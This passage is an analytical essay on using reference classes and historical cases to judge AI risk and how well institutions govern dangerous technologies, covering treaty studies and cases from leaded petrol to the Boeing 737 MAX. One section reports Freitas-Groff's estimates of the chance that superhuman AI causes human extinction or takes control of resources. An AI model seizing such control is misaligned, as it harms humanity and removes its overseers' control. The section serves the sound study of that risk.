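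Later forecasts of AI give a mixed picture. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, collected predictions for 2025 from people who mostly expected rapid progress. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The last error matters for governance because legislators often wait for public pressure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Even so, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence,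 meaning AI far more capable than people.

The forecasters' mistakes about AI were mainly about how fast the technology would advance, and only indirectly about institutions. These mistakes matter most for judging whether governments will respond in time. For example, a legislature that takes ten years to act may be ready for a technology that arrives in twenty years but far too late for one that arrives in five.

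The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so that accuracy gives little reason to adopt a forecaster's views on the larger danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. Similar tournaments on laws, treaties and enforcement would at least show which forecasters understand how institutions behave over that period.

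### A worked example with six classes

The fullest attempt to apply reference classes to the danger from AI is by Zach Freitas-Groff. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, considers superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board. The study estimates two things: the chance that such AI causes human extinction, and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. Each reference class supplies several estimates, which Freitas-Groff combines into weighted averages. These are the averages for a period of fifty years:

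| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources under AI control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | No estimate |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 20% |
| Earlier major inventions | 3.9% | 14% (chance of transforming society) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | No estimate |

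The first two rows show how much the estimated risk of extinction depends on the class. Extinction is a serious possibility if AI is like the arrival of humans among other animals, but more than a thousand times less likely if AI is like an asteroid, a supernova or an engineered disease. Freitas-Groff gives these two classes the most weight, and suspects that the low figure is too low for AI because, unlike an asteroid, a system that pursues goals could hunt down survivors.

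There is almost as much room for choice within a single class. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, that gives an extinction rate of 50%. But gorillas and chimpanzees are clever too, and their arrival caused no extinctions that Freitas-Groff knows of. Averaging over the eight species of great ape lowers the rate to about 6%, and averaging over all 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. The three calculations use the same fossil evidence and differ only in how clever an animal must be to count.

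Comparing AI with past inventions has a similar problem. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimates depend heavily on the probability Freitas-Groff assumed before counting. They also depend on what counts as one invention. Grouping threatening inventions into broad categories gives a 5% chance of extinction, while counting them individually gives 0.6%.

Reasonable measures of how many resources the more powerful party controls can give very different answers. Humans use about half of the world's land, but humans and their domesticated species make up only 0.016% of the mass of living things. Nearly everyone is a citizen of some state, but governments in rich countries employ only about 18% of workers.

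Even the method of averaging makes a large difference. The ordinary average over all the classes gives about a 4% chance of extinction. A geometric average, which counts a tenfold difference between small numbers as much as one between large numbers, gives about 0.03% from the same data. Taking all these choices together, Freitas-Groff puts the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The range for AI control of current human resources is narrower, from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%.

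Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk of extinction is too large to dismiss, that most of the classes don't make it more likely than not, and that AI will probably control far more than the extinction figures alone suggest. The last conclusion needs care because "control" is a loose term here. The figure for AI systems so far comes largely from estimates of how much work machines could automate, but a machine that does a job doesn't necessarily decide anything. Similarly, people give resources to governments partly because they can vote on how those resources are spent.

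The study also estimates how dangerous superhuman AI might be, rather than how well institutions manage danger, and its classes differ in whether anybody was trying to manage it. No regulator protected mammoths, but regulators do oversee car makers, and 58.5% of car models had at least one recall within fifty years of production. Freitas-Groff counts a recall as a defect, but it may be a governance success, since an authority found a fault and made the company fix it. Using these rates to measure governance failure would therefore sometimes count successes as failures. Freitas-Groff also notes that a society that cares more about safety will record more defects.

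### The claim that AI has no usable reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this kind of estimate in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They think a sceptic could reasonably accept a probability based on past cases, a reliable theory or a forecaster's proven record, but that none of these exists for AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well past cases predict new ones. Earlier tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next. For car accidents, changing the reference class might alter an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which would have been the first, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan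 and Kapoor consider human extinction caused by AI much harder still. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having observed one. They have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable model for AI, where the uncertainty is about technical progress and human decisions.

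A good record on ordinary questions does little to show that a forecaster's estimate of a tiny risk is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for this is hard to rebut. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the better forecaster scoring higher on a standard scoring rule. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

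The argument about past cases supports a weaker conclusion, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call AI's lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, a distant comparison should count for less than a close one, but it may still count for something. They also allow that history can offer qualitative insight. That position is reasonable for extinction, where estimates vary enormously, but it leaves open how much numerical weight past cases deserve on narrower questions about institutions.

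Forecasters who defend such probabilities reply that everyone makes a forecast, and that calling the risk negligible is one that is harder to check. Governments also have to plan for events with hardly any precedent, such as the use of nuclear weapons in a war between major powers. Forecasters can also revise a number as evidence comes in. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. That is a good case for writing probabilities down, although people estimating the risk of human extinction from AI have much less to observe than those forecasters, who could watch an army gather at a border and soon found out whether they were right.

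Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's hunch isn't one. This is a good reason to prefer a published reference class to a number alone, because citizens can read a list of cases and object that one doesn't belong, which they can't do with an expert's intuition.

Some of the confusion comes from the term "outside view". Kokotajlo recommended using it far more in 2019, but argued two years later, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, that the term was doing more harm than good. People were applying it to trend extrapolation, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that roughly a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The good results from forecasting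 research were making methods that the research hadn't tested seem respectable.

Kokotajlo also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which use fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, most appeals to past governance are analogies. Someone who cites nuclear weapons, aviation and the ozone layer has three cases, picked with the outcomes already known. Flyvbjerg measured cost the same way across 258 projects, so the success of his method is little reason to trust an argument from those three cases.

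Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". That seems too strict, because the distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from causes is useful. Asking people who appeal to the outside view which cases they have in mind, and how many, is usually enough.

Another complaint is that each side picks the reference class that suits it, a practice known as "reference-class tennis". One person cites the ozone treaty and the other responds with the financial crisis. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks using reference classes is still informative, since some are more plausible than others and the results show which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction has to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals. The two sides can then argue about that comparison,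 which is more productive than exchanging examples.

### Whether the objection also counts against hope

If AI has no usable reference class, history supports neither hopeful nor alarming arguments about it. A person who thinks animal extinctions are irrelevant to AI because nothing like AI has happened before can't then cite the ozone treaty as a reason to expect a good outcome. Past cases would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they would leave a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe unchanged, whether it started at 10% or 0.1%.

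A near-zero estimate of the risk of disaster needs support, just as a higher estimate does, so it can't be the default when there is no evidence from history. People usually support a low estimate by pointing out that others have often predicted disaster and humanity is still here. That argument relies on a base rate from a class of past alarms, so anyone who rejects all reference classes has to give it up too.

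The objection weakens some hopeful claims more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, where the main unknowns are whether superintelligent AI is possible and whether people could control it. Whether governments will respond to warnings is a more familiar question, because legislatures have often dealt with industry lobbying, scientific disagreement and the fear of losing out to foreign competitors. A person could accept everything in the 2024 essay and still use past cases to predict that Congress will probably do something about AI. History provides much less support for the prediction that its response will prevent irreversible harm, because that depends on how the technology behaves.

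Pessimists face the same limit. Past cases may show that governments usually act late, but not that acting late will be fatal this time. That claim has to come from an inside view of AI, as do hopeful claims such as the idea that the easiest AI designs to build will also be easy to control.

The distinction also helps reconcile Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay with their more recent work with Bommasani, which treats existing institutions as a source of stability. The two are consistent if the later claim is about how institutions tend to behave, but would conflict if it were that past successes make an AI catastrophe unlikely.

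### Choosing the classes in practice

The best protection against picking a convenient class of cases is to write down the rule for including them before looking at how they turned out. The rule must not depend on success or failure, even indirectly. "Dangerous technologies that the world brought under control" is obviously unusable. "Technologies that have an international agency" is less obviously biased, but governments create such an agency only after agreeing on something, so the rule leaves out cases where they never agreed. A better rule might be "every technology since 1900 that a national academy of sciences warned could kill a million people", which would include obscure cases as well as famous ones.

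Analysts already know how the famous cases ended, which can bias the rule they write for selecting cases. An analyst who knows that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 may write a rule that happens to include nuclear weapons and exclude a case that turned out worse. One partial solution is for one person to write the rule and another to find the cases. They can also publish the cases they considered and left out, so that critics can check whether the exclusions all favour one side.

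Since no single class is the right one, it makes sense to use several, each built around a feature of AI that could plausibly affect how well institutions handle it. Here is an invented example, which counts a case as a success if institutions avoided the harm:

| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons that could kill millions | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Technologies that rival powers raced to develop | 10 | 4 | 40% |
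| Profitable products that turned out to be harmful | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Technologies that spread through the whole economy | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The four success rates average 40%, but reporting only the average would leave out most of the information in the table. The rates range from 20% to 75%, and only the weapons class has a rate above one half. The last class has just five cases, so reclassifying one failure as a success would double its rate from 20% to 40%. The same change would raise the rate for products only from 25% to 30%.

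The classes may also share cases. Nuclear weapons belong in both of the first two rows, so those rows are not independent evidence. Adding a fifth class mostly containing the same weapons would make the optimistic figure look better supported without adding much information.

An optimist who relies on the 75% has to argue that AI resembles a weapon more than a profitable product, even though private companies are building it and selling it to the public. A pessimist who relies on the 25% has to explain why governments would treat AI as they once treated cigarettes, given that AI might kill millions of people.

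## Counting the successes and the failures

Nobody has a full list of the dangers institutions have faced and how well they handled each one. The best substitutes are an analysis of research on treaties, a European collection of case studies about early warnings, and a short survey of attempts to deal with problems decades in advance. They use different cases and standards, so merging their results into one success rate would make no sense.

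### What research on treaties has found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), led by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, is the largest of these counts. The work took ten years, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The team ended up with 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

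In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. Even some of the best social results came from a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which they linked to less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. They linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour.

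The title of the 2022 paper is stronger than this evidence supports, because a treaty may have an effect that studies fail to detect. Suppose a treaty cuts a pollutant by 10%, but emissions vary so much between countries that the margin of error is 16 percentage points either way. The result is compatible with both no cut and a 26% cut. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties may lack rigorous studies.

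The method may also favour trade. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how far off the estimate is likely to be by chance, and it shrinks as the data grow. Four times as much data typically halves the standard error and doubles the z-statistic, even though the treaty's effect is no larger. Economists can often use yearly trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while human rights researchers can score fewer than 200 countries each year. Part of the gap between the fields may therefore come from the larger amount of data on trade.

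A more basic problem is that governments choose which treaties to join. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* describes two contradictory studies of the Convention Against Torture. In one, countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, and in the other they were more likely to do so. Hoffman's team suggested that authoritarian governments may sign such treaties for an immediate political advantage. If so, comparing members with non-members partly measures what kind of government signs. The children's convention is even harder to study because nearly every country joined within about five years, leaving researchers with few non-members for comparison.

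Trends over time can make treaties look more or less effective than they are. Human rights monitors have become stricter, which can make a country look worse after it joins a treaty even if its conduct has not changed. *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) warns that researchers who ignore long-term trends may also credit a treaty with an improvement that was happening anyway. The finding that the children's convention increased child labour therefore deserves little weight. The failure to find large benefits in five fields deserves more, though it does not prove that the treaties failed.

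*International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the project's plan, already included comparisons of results by field and by enforcement, so the team at least did not find the difference between trade and the other fields by searching the data for patterns.

### How much depends on enforcement

The team examined four features that might make countries keep their promises: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, which includes financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with better results. If the same held for national laws, it would be a discouraging sign for the many recent AI laws that rely mainly on disclosure.

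But the finding rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental treaties and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the evidence for enforcement comes from two environmental treaties, and anything else those two have in common could explain their results.

With so few treaties, a pattern can easily appear by chance. Suppose treaties work 30% of the time whatever their design. Two treaties that share a feature would then both work 9% of the time. If researchers tested four features, each shared by a different pair of treaties, the chance that at least one feature would have a perfect record is about 31%. Additional studies of the same two treaties would measure their effects more precisely but would not show whether enforcement works elsewhere.

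Other evidence also suggests that voluntary rules often achieve little. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* looked at a voluntary World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after the code was adopted, most of the informed people the researchers consulted in four rich countries said it had caused no significant change in policy. To explain this, the researchers drew on earlier work by Hoffman and a colleague, who had argued that treaties with social aims need incentives that suit the participants, some way of securing compliance, and well-funded groups that push for action.

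Incentives may explain why trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, as Nautilus reports. If one country breaks a promise to lower tariffs, its partner can raise tariffs in return. A government can't respond to torture in kind, because torturing its own citizens would put no pressure on the other government. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a similar distinction among environmental problems, which some researchers call "benign" when countries want the same outcome and "malign" when their interests conflict. Some of these researchers put ozone in the benign group for the European Community. The labels are useful for prediction only if researchers assign them before they know whether a treaty worked.

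Barrett et al. (2024) argue that governments can build the incentive into an agreement. They recommend narrow, binding climate treaties that countries can enforce through trade, and cite the Montreal Protocol and MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. These successes are consistent with Hoffman's results, but they add only a little to the evidence because there are just two and Barrett et al. chose them.

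Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of participants, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone accepts it. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date a treaty was signed, smaller from ratification, and absent from the date it came into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating changes how governments behave. Governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change, which is similar to what Murdoch and Sandler concluded about the first cuts in CFCs.

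### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two collections of cases in which people warned about a product or technology. The first volume (2001) had 14 case studies, and the second added 20 more in 750 pages, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. The cases include asbestos, mercury, second-hand smoke and the pesticide DDT.

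The agency presents the project as an illustration of the damage done by neglecting or misusing precaution. Cases that illustrate neglect can't show how often it happens, so the two volumes aren't evidence that institutions nearly always ignore warnings. The cases are more useful for learning why institutions were slow. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency asked contributors to the first volume to judge decisions by the spirit of the times, which gives some protection against hindsight bias.

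The first volume included no false alarms, cases where governments took precautions that proved unnecessary, and the agency later acknowledged this gap. The editors had looked for false alarms but found none strong enough to include, though they thought the year-2000 computer problem might be worth examining later. For the second volume, researchers went through 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four: an American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to a disease of maize. The Nature Institute quotes the report's conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced", and PreventionWeb goes further, saying the result shows that precaution is nearly always beneficial.

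The figure of 4 in 88, which is under 5%, doesn't measure how often warnings turn out to be false. A hostile commentary at Cambridge Network points out that a case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had already acted and scientists were highly confident that the risk was low. Undecided cases could not count as false alarms. If, for illustration, 30 of the 88 cases were undecided, the real share of false alarms could be anywhere from 5% (4 in 88) to 39% (34 in 88).

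The 88 cases came from people who thought regulators had overreacted, so they were not a sample of all warnings. The result is therefore good evidence that critics of regulation often cite poor examples, but much weaker evidence about precaution in general, because even when a danger is real, a government can respond with a rule that does more harm than good.

### Acting decades ahead

People who want institutions to prepare now for transformative AI are often asking them to take the unusual step of acting on a danger that nobody has yet experienced. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, looked for earlier examples in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). It wanted cases in which people tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were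 working.

Rick Korzekwa, the main author, spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored 19 of them from 0 to 10, with an average of 5.6. Years of advance notice and lack of feedback made up about two thirds of the score. None of the cases beat the group's existing benchmark, the case of Leó Szilárd, a physicist who saw in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and tried to keep the research secret. Korzekwa found no clear example of prescient action, but thought six cases deserved further study.

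The highest score, 7.1, went to antibiotic resistance. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in a 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. William Kirby had already described penicillin-resistant staphylococci in 1944, but AI Impacts thought Fleming's warning came more than twenty years before anyone documented such bacteria. Under the survey's formula, going from twenty years' notice to none lowers a score by about three points. Fleming was still early if the danger is widespread untreatable infection, but the mistake shows how rough half-hour reviews are.

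The most interesting result is that people had some feedback to learn from in every case. On a scale where 10 means no feedback at all, the average score was 3.8 and no case scored above 7. Planners preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss could watch other countries' wars while they fortified the Alps. AI Impacts suggests that useful feedback may be common enough that people preparing for AI will get some too, or that AI may be unusual in offering so little. A list of past problems isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

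The survey measured how closely cases resembled preparation for AI, not whether they succeeded, so it gives no success rate for acting decades ahead. It does suggest that examples of acting that early are rare, so optimists and pessimists both have very little history to cite on that question.

### A standard for individual cases

Individual cases show what the counts leave out, such as who knew about a danger and why they didn't act. This section uses the strictest of the four standards described earlier. A case is a success if institutions prevented most of the harm that people had credibly warned about and their rules did less damage than they prevented. If a rule or treaty has a stated aim, the relevant harm is whatever it was meant to stop.

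### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped car engines from knocking. Three years later five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public and the government noticed. The US Surgeon General held a conference on the danger the following month.

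A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. For the next four decades, most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist at a laboratory funded by the lead and car companies. Kehoe argued that lead was naturally present in the body and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

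American regulators ordered the first reductions in 1973. By then they had another motive, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new exhaust rules. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol, or about 2.6 each.

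Institutions began to act 48 years after they were warned. They required proof of harm before they would restrict the product, but they left the research to companies that had a financial interest in not finding any.

### The 2008 financial crisis

In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bundle of mortgages. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator all objected, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts. The insurer AIG later sold huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage investments. It didn't have enough money to pay the claims, and the government had to rescue it in September 2008.

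The Federal Reserve had the power to restrict abusive mortgages from 1994 but issued broad rules only in July 2008, after the market had collapsed. Many lenders sold their loans, so they lost little if borrowers failed to pay. The banks selling investments backed by these loans paid the agencies that rated those investments. Rising house prices also hid the problem for years, since borrowers who couldn't afford their payments could refinance or sell.

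The American economy lost about 8.7 million jobs in the 2008 financial crisis. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that estimates of lost output ranged from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. An official inquiry concluded that the crisis had been avoidable, although four of its ten members dissented over the causes. One of the four mainly blamed government housing policy, which would still make the crisis a failure of governance, though of a different kind.

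Institutions acted much faster once the damage was obvious. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue within three weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and passed a major reform of financial regulation in 2010. The rescue may well have prevented something worse, but it came ten years after Born's warning.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation while its scientists tried to turn anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons.

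In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, but the treaty provided no inspectors to check. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992.

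The Biological Weapons Convention meets the weakest standard of success because governments adopted a rule, but it failed to stop one of its sponsors from building the weapons it banned. Someone who defines the harm as biological warfare could call the treaty a success because no such war took place, but would still have to show that the treaty was the reason. Governments gave the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 its own inspectors, but talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

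### Commercial aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Flying has the strongest long-run record of any case here. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers' risk of dying per flight worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a drop of about 39 times. Fares also fell a great deal over the same half-century, so the safety gains did not make flying unaffordable.

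Institutions learned largely from disasters. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. Investigators who don't work for the regulator examine crashes and publish the causes. Since 1976 NASA has also collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and air traffic controllers, which lets the industry learn from errors that killed nobody. Airlines have their own reasons to cooperate, since a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens away customers.

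The 737 MAX shows how the same system can fail. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down automatically if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a false reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. In December FAA analysts estimated that the flaw, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. The agency had already told pilots how to respond, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had already done so.

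Boeing employees had done much of the certification on the FAA's behalf. The company also had a strong motive to avoid a finding that pilots needed simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if such training was required. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about the software. Regulators let the plane fly again in the United States only after 20 months and extensive changes.

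These two cases overlap, so they are awkward to count. Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018 to 2022 includes both MAX crashes, so aviation as a whole remained a success even with them counted. A forecaster asking whether institutions can make a technology safe over several decades should count aviation once, as a success. If the question is whether a regulator will catch a dangerous flaw in a new product, the forecaster should count individual aircraft designs, which makes the MAX one failure among many approvals that went well.

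### Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into conditions for its grants in 1976, and began relaxing them in 1978 as evidence of safety grew.

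No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, and the precautions adopted at Asilomar did little to delay its benefits. Patients were using insulin from genetically engineered bacteria by 1982. Asilomar looks like a rare example of people with a professional interest in a technology restraining themselves before any harm occurred.

One reason to doubt this is that the danger may never have been large, the same difficulty as with the year-2000 repairs. Laboratories worldwide have since done similar work under much looser rules without causing an epidemic, so the original precautions probably prevented little harm. They may still have been sensible, as insurance can be for someone whose house never burns down.

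Another reason for doubt is that Soviet scientists, who were outside the agreement, continued recombinant DNA experiments during the pause. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, was just starting, and the Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. At best, the meeting handled the risk of accidents among scientists willing to cooperate.

### American controls on encryption

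Institutions also fail when they restrict something useful without preventing much harm. From 1954 the United States treated encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. The restriction did limited damage while encryption was mainly a military tool. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and by the 1990s online commerce depended on encryption.

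The government generally let companies export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used spare time on about 120 computers to find one such key in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that American customers could buy would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

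The export controls did not stop people abroad from getting strong encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Supporters later printed its code in a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 1996 a federal court ruled that source code was protected speech, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

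Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could make many websites and browsers use the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed. Defenders of the controls can reply that the controls helped American intelligence agencies read foreign messages for decades. Outsiders can't check how much this was worth, so the verdict of failure is less certain than for leaded petrol. The verdict still seems right for the 1990s, because the people the agencies most wanted to watch could get strong encryption elsewhere.

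### Scoring the cases

This table applies the same standard to every case:

| Case | Warning | Effective response | Main reason for the outcome | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | First US cuts in 1973 | Industry controlled the research | Failure |
| 2008 financial crisis | 1998 | Reform in 2010, after the crisis | Regulators did not use or seek powers; lenders passed on the risk | Failure |
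| Soviet biological weapons | 1979 | Admission in 1992 | The treaty had no inspections | Failure |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | Grounding in March 2019, after a second crash | The maker did much of the certification | Failure |
| Commercial aviation | Repeated crashes | Steady improvement over decades | Investigators published causes; airlines lost money from crashes | Success |
| Asilomar | 1974 | Guidelines in 1975 and 1976 | Scientists cooperated, but the danger may have been small | Disputed |
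| Encryption controls | Objections from the 1970s | Most controls dropped in 2000 | The product was easy to copy and available abroad | Failure through over-restriction |

One clear success in seven cases is not a base rate. These cases are well documented and show different ways governance can go wrong, so the list probably contains more failures than a fair sample would. Adding the Montreal Protocol and a few other famous treaties would raise the share of successes without making the sample fairer.

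The cases are more useful for comparing causes. Visible harm seems to speed up the response. Everyone knows when and where an airliner has crashed, and regulators grounded the MAX within five months of the first accident. Leaded petrol slowly harmed millions of people, none of whom could identify the petrol responsible, and the response took decades. Bad mortgages also stayed hidden while house prices rose. But institutions can act before harm is visible, as they did with the year-2000 repairs.

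The incentives of the people being regulated matter in nearly every case. Airlines lose money when planes crash, while oil companies, mortgage lenders and Boeing all stood to gain from playing down a risk. The results for trade treaties also fit. This pattern is the best supported, but it is also the easiest to read into a case afterwards, because almost any organisation has some motive for what it did. The MAX crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, so an analyst in 2015 could plausibly have predicted that self-interest would keep the plane safe. In a fair test, analysts would write down who gains from caution before they learn the outcome.

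Enforcement predicts success less reliably than the treaty research suggests. The lack of it clearly mattered for biological weapons. But the Federal Reserve and the FAA had the legal power to act in time and didn't use it, and the American government enforced its encryption controls vigorously to little benefit. Enforcement probably helps only when the enforcer has good information, wants to act and is targeting something it can control.

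The remaining lessons each come from a single case. Asilomar is the only example here of scientists restraining themselves, and encryption is the only example of over-restriction, so we can't tell from either how common such outcomes are. Aviation is the only clear success, and it took decades of fatal accidents to achieve.

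## Correcting for luck and for missing cases

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Optimists cite this record more than almost any other, and it is perfect so far if success means avoiding harm. But luck can also produce a perfect record, especially over a short period, and we can roughly calculate how much luck this one would have taken.

### Eight decades without nuclear war

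Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of nuclear war is the same in every decade and that each decade is independent of the others. If the risk is 1% a decade, the chance of eight quiet decades is 0.99 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 0.92. Other levels of risk give these results:

| Risk of nuclear war per decade | Chance of eight quiet decades |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
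| 10% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.004 |

Eight quiet decades therefore favour a risk of 1% per decade over one of 20% by 0.92 to 0.17, or about 5.5 to 1. They don't rule out 20%, because events with a one-in-six chance often happen, but they come close to ruling out 50%. They barely help distinguish 1% from 0.1%, since a quiet period was very likely either way.

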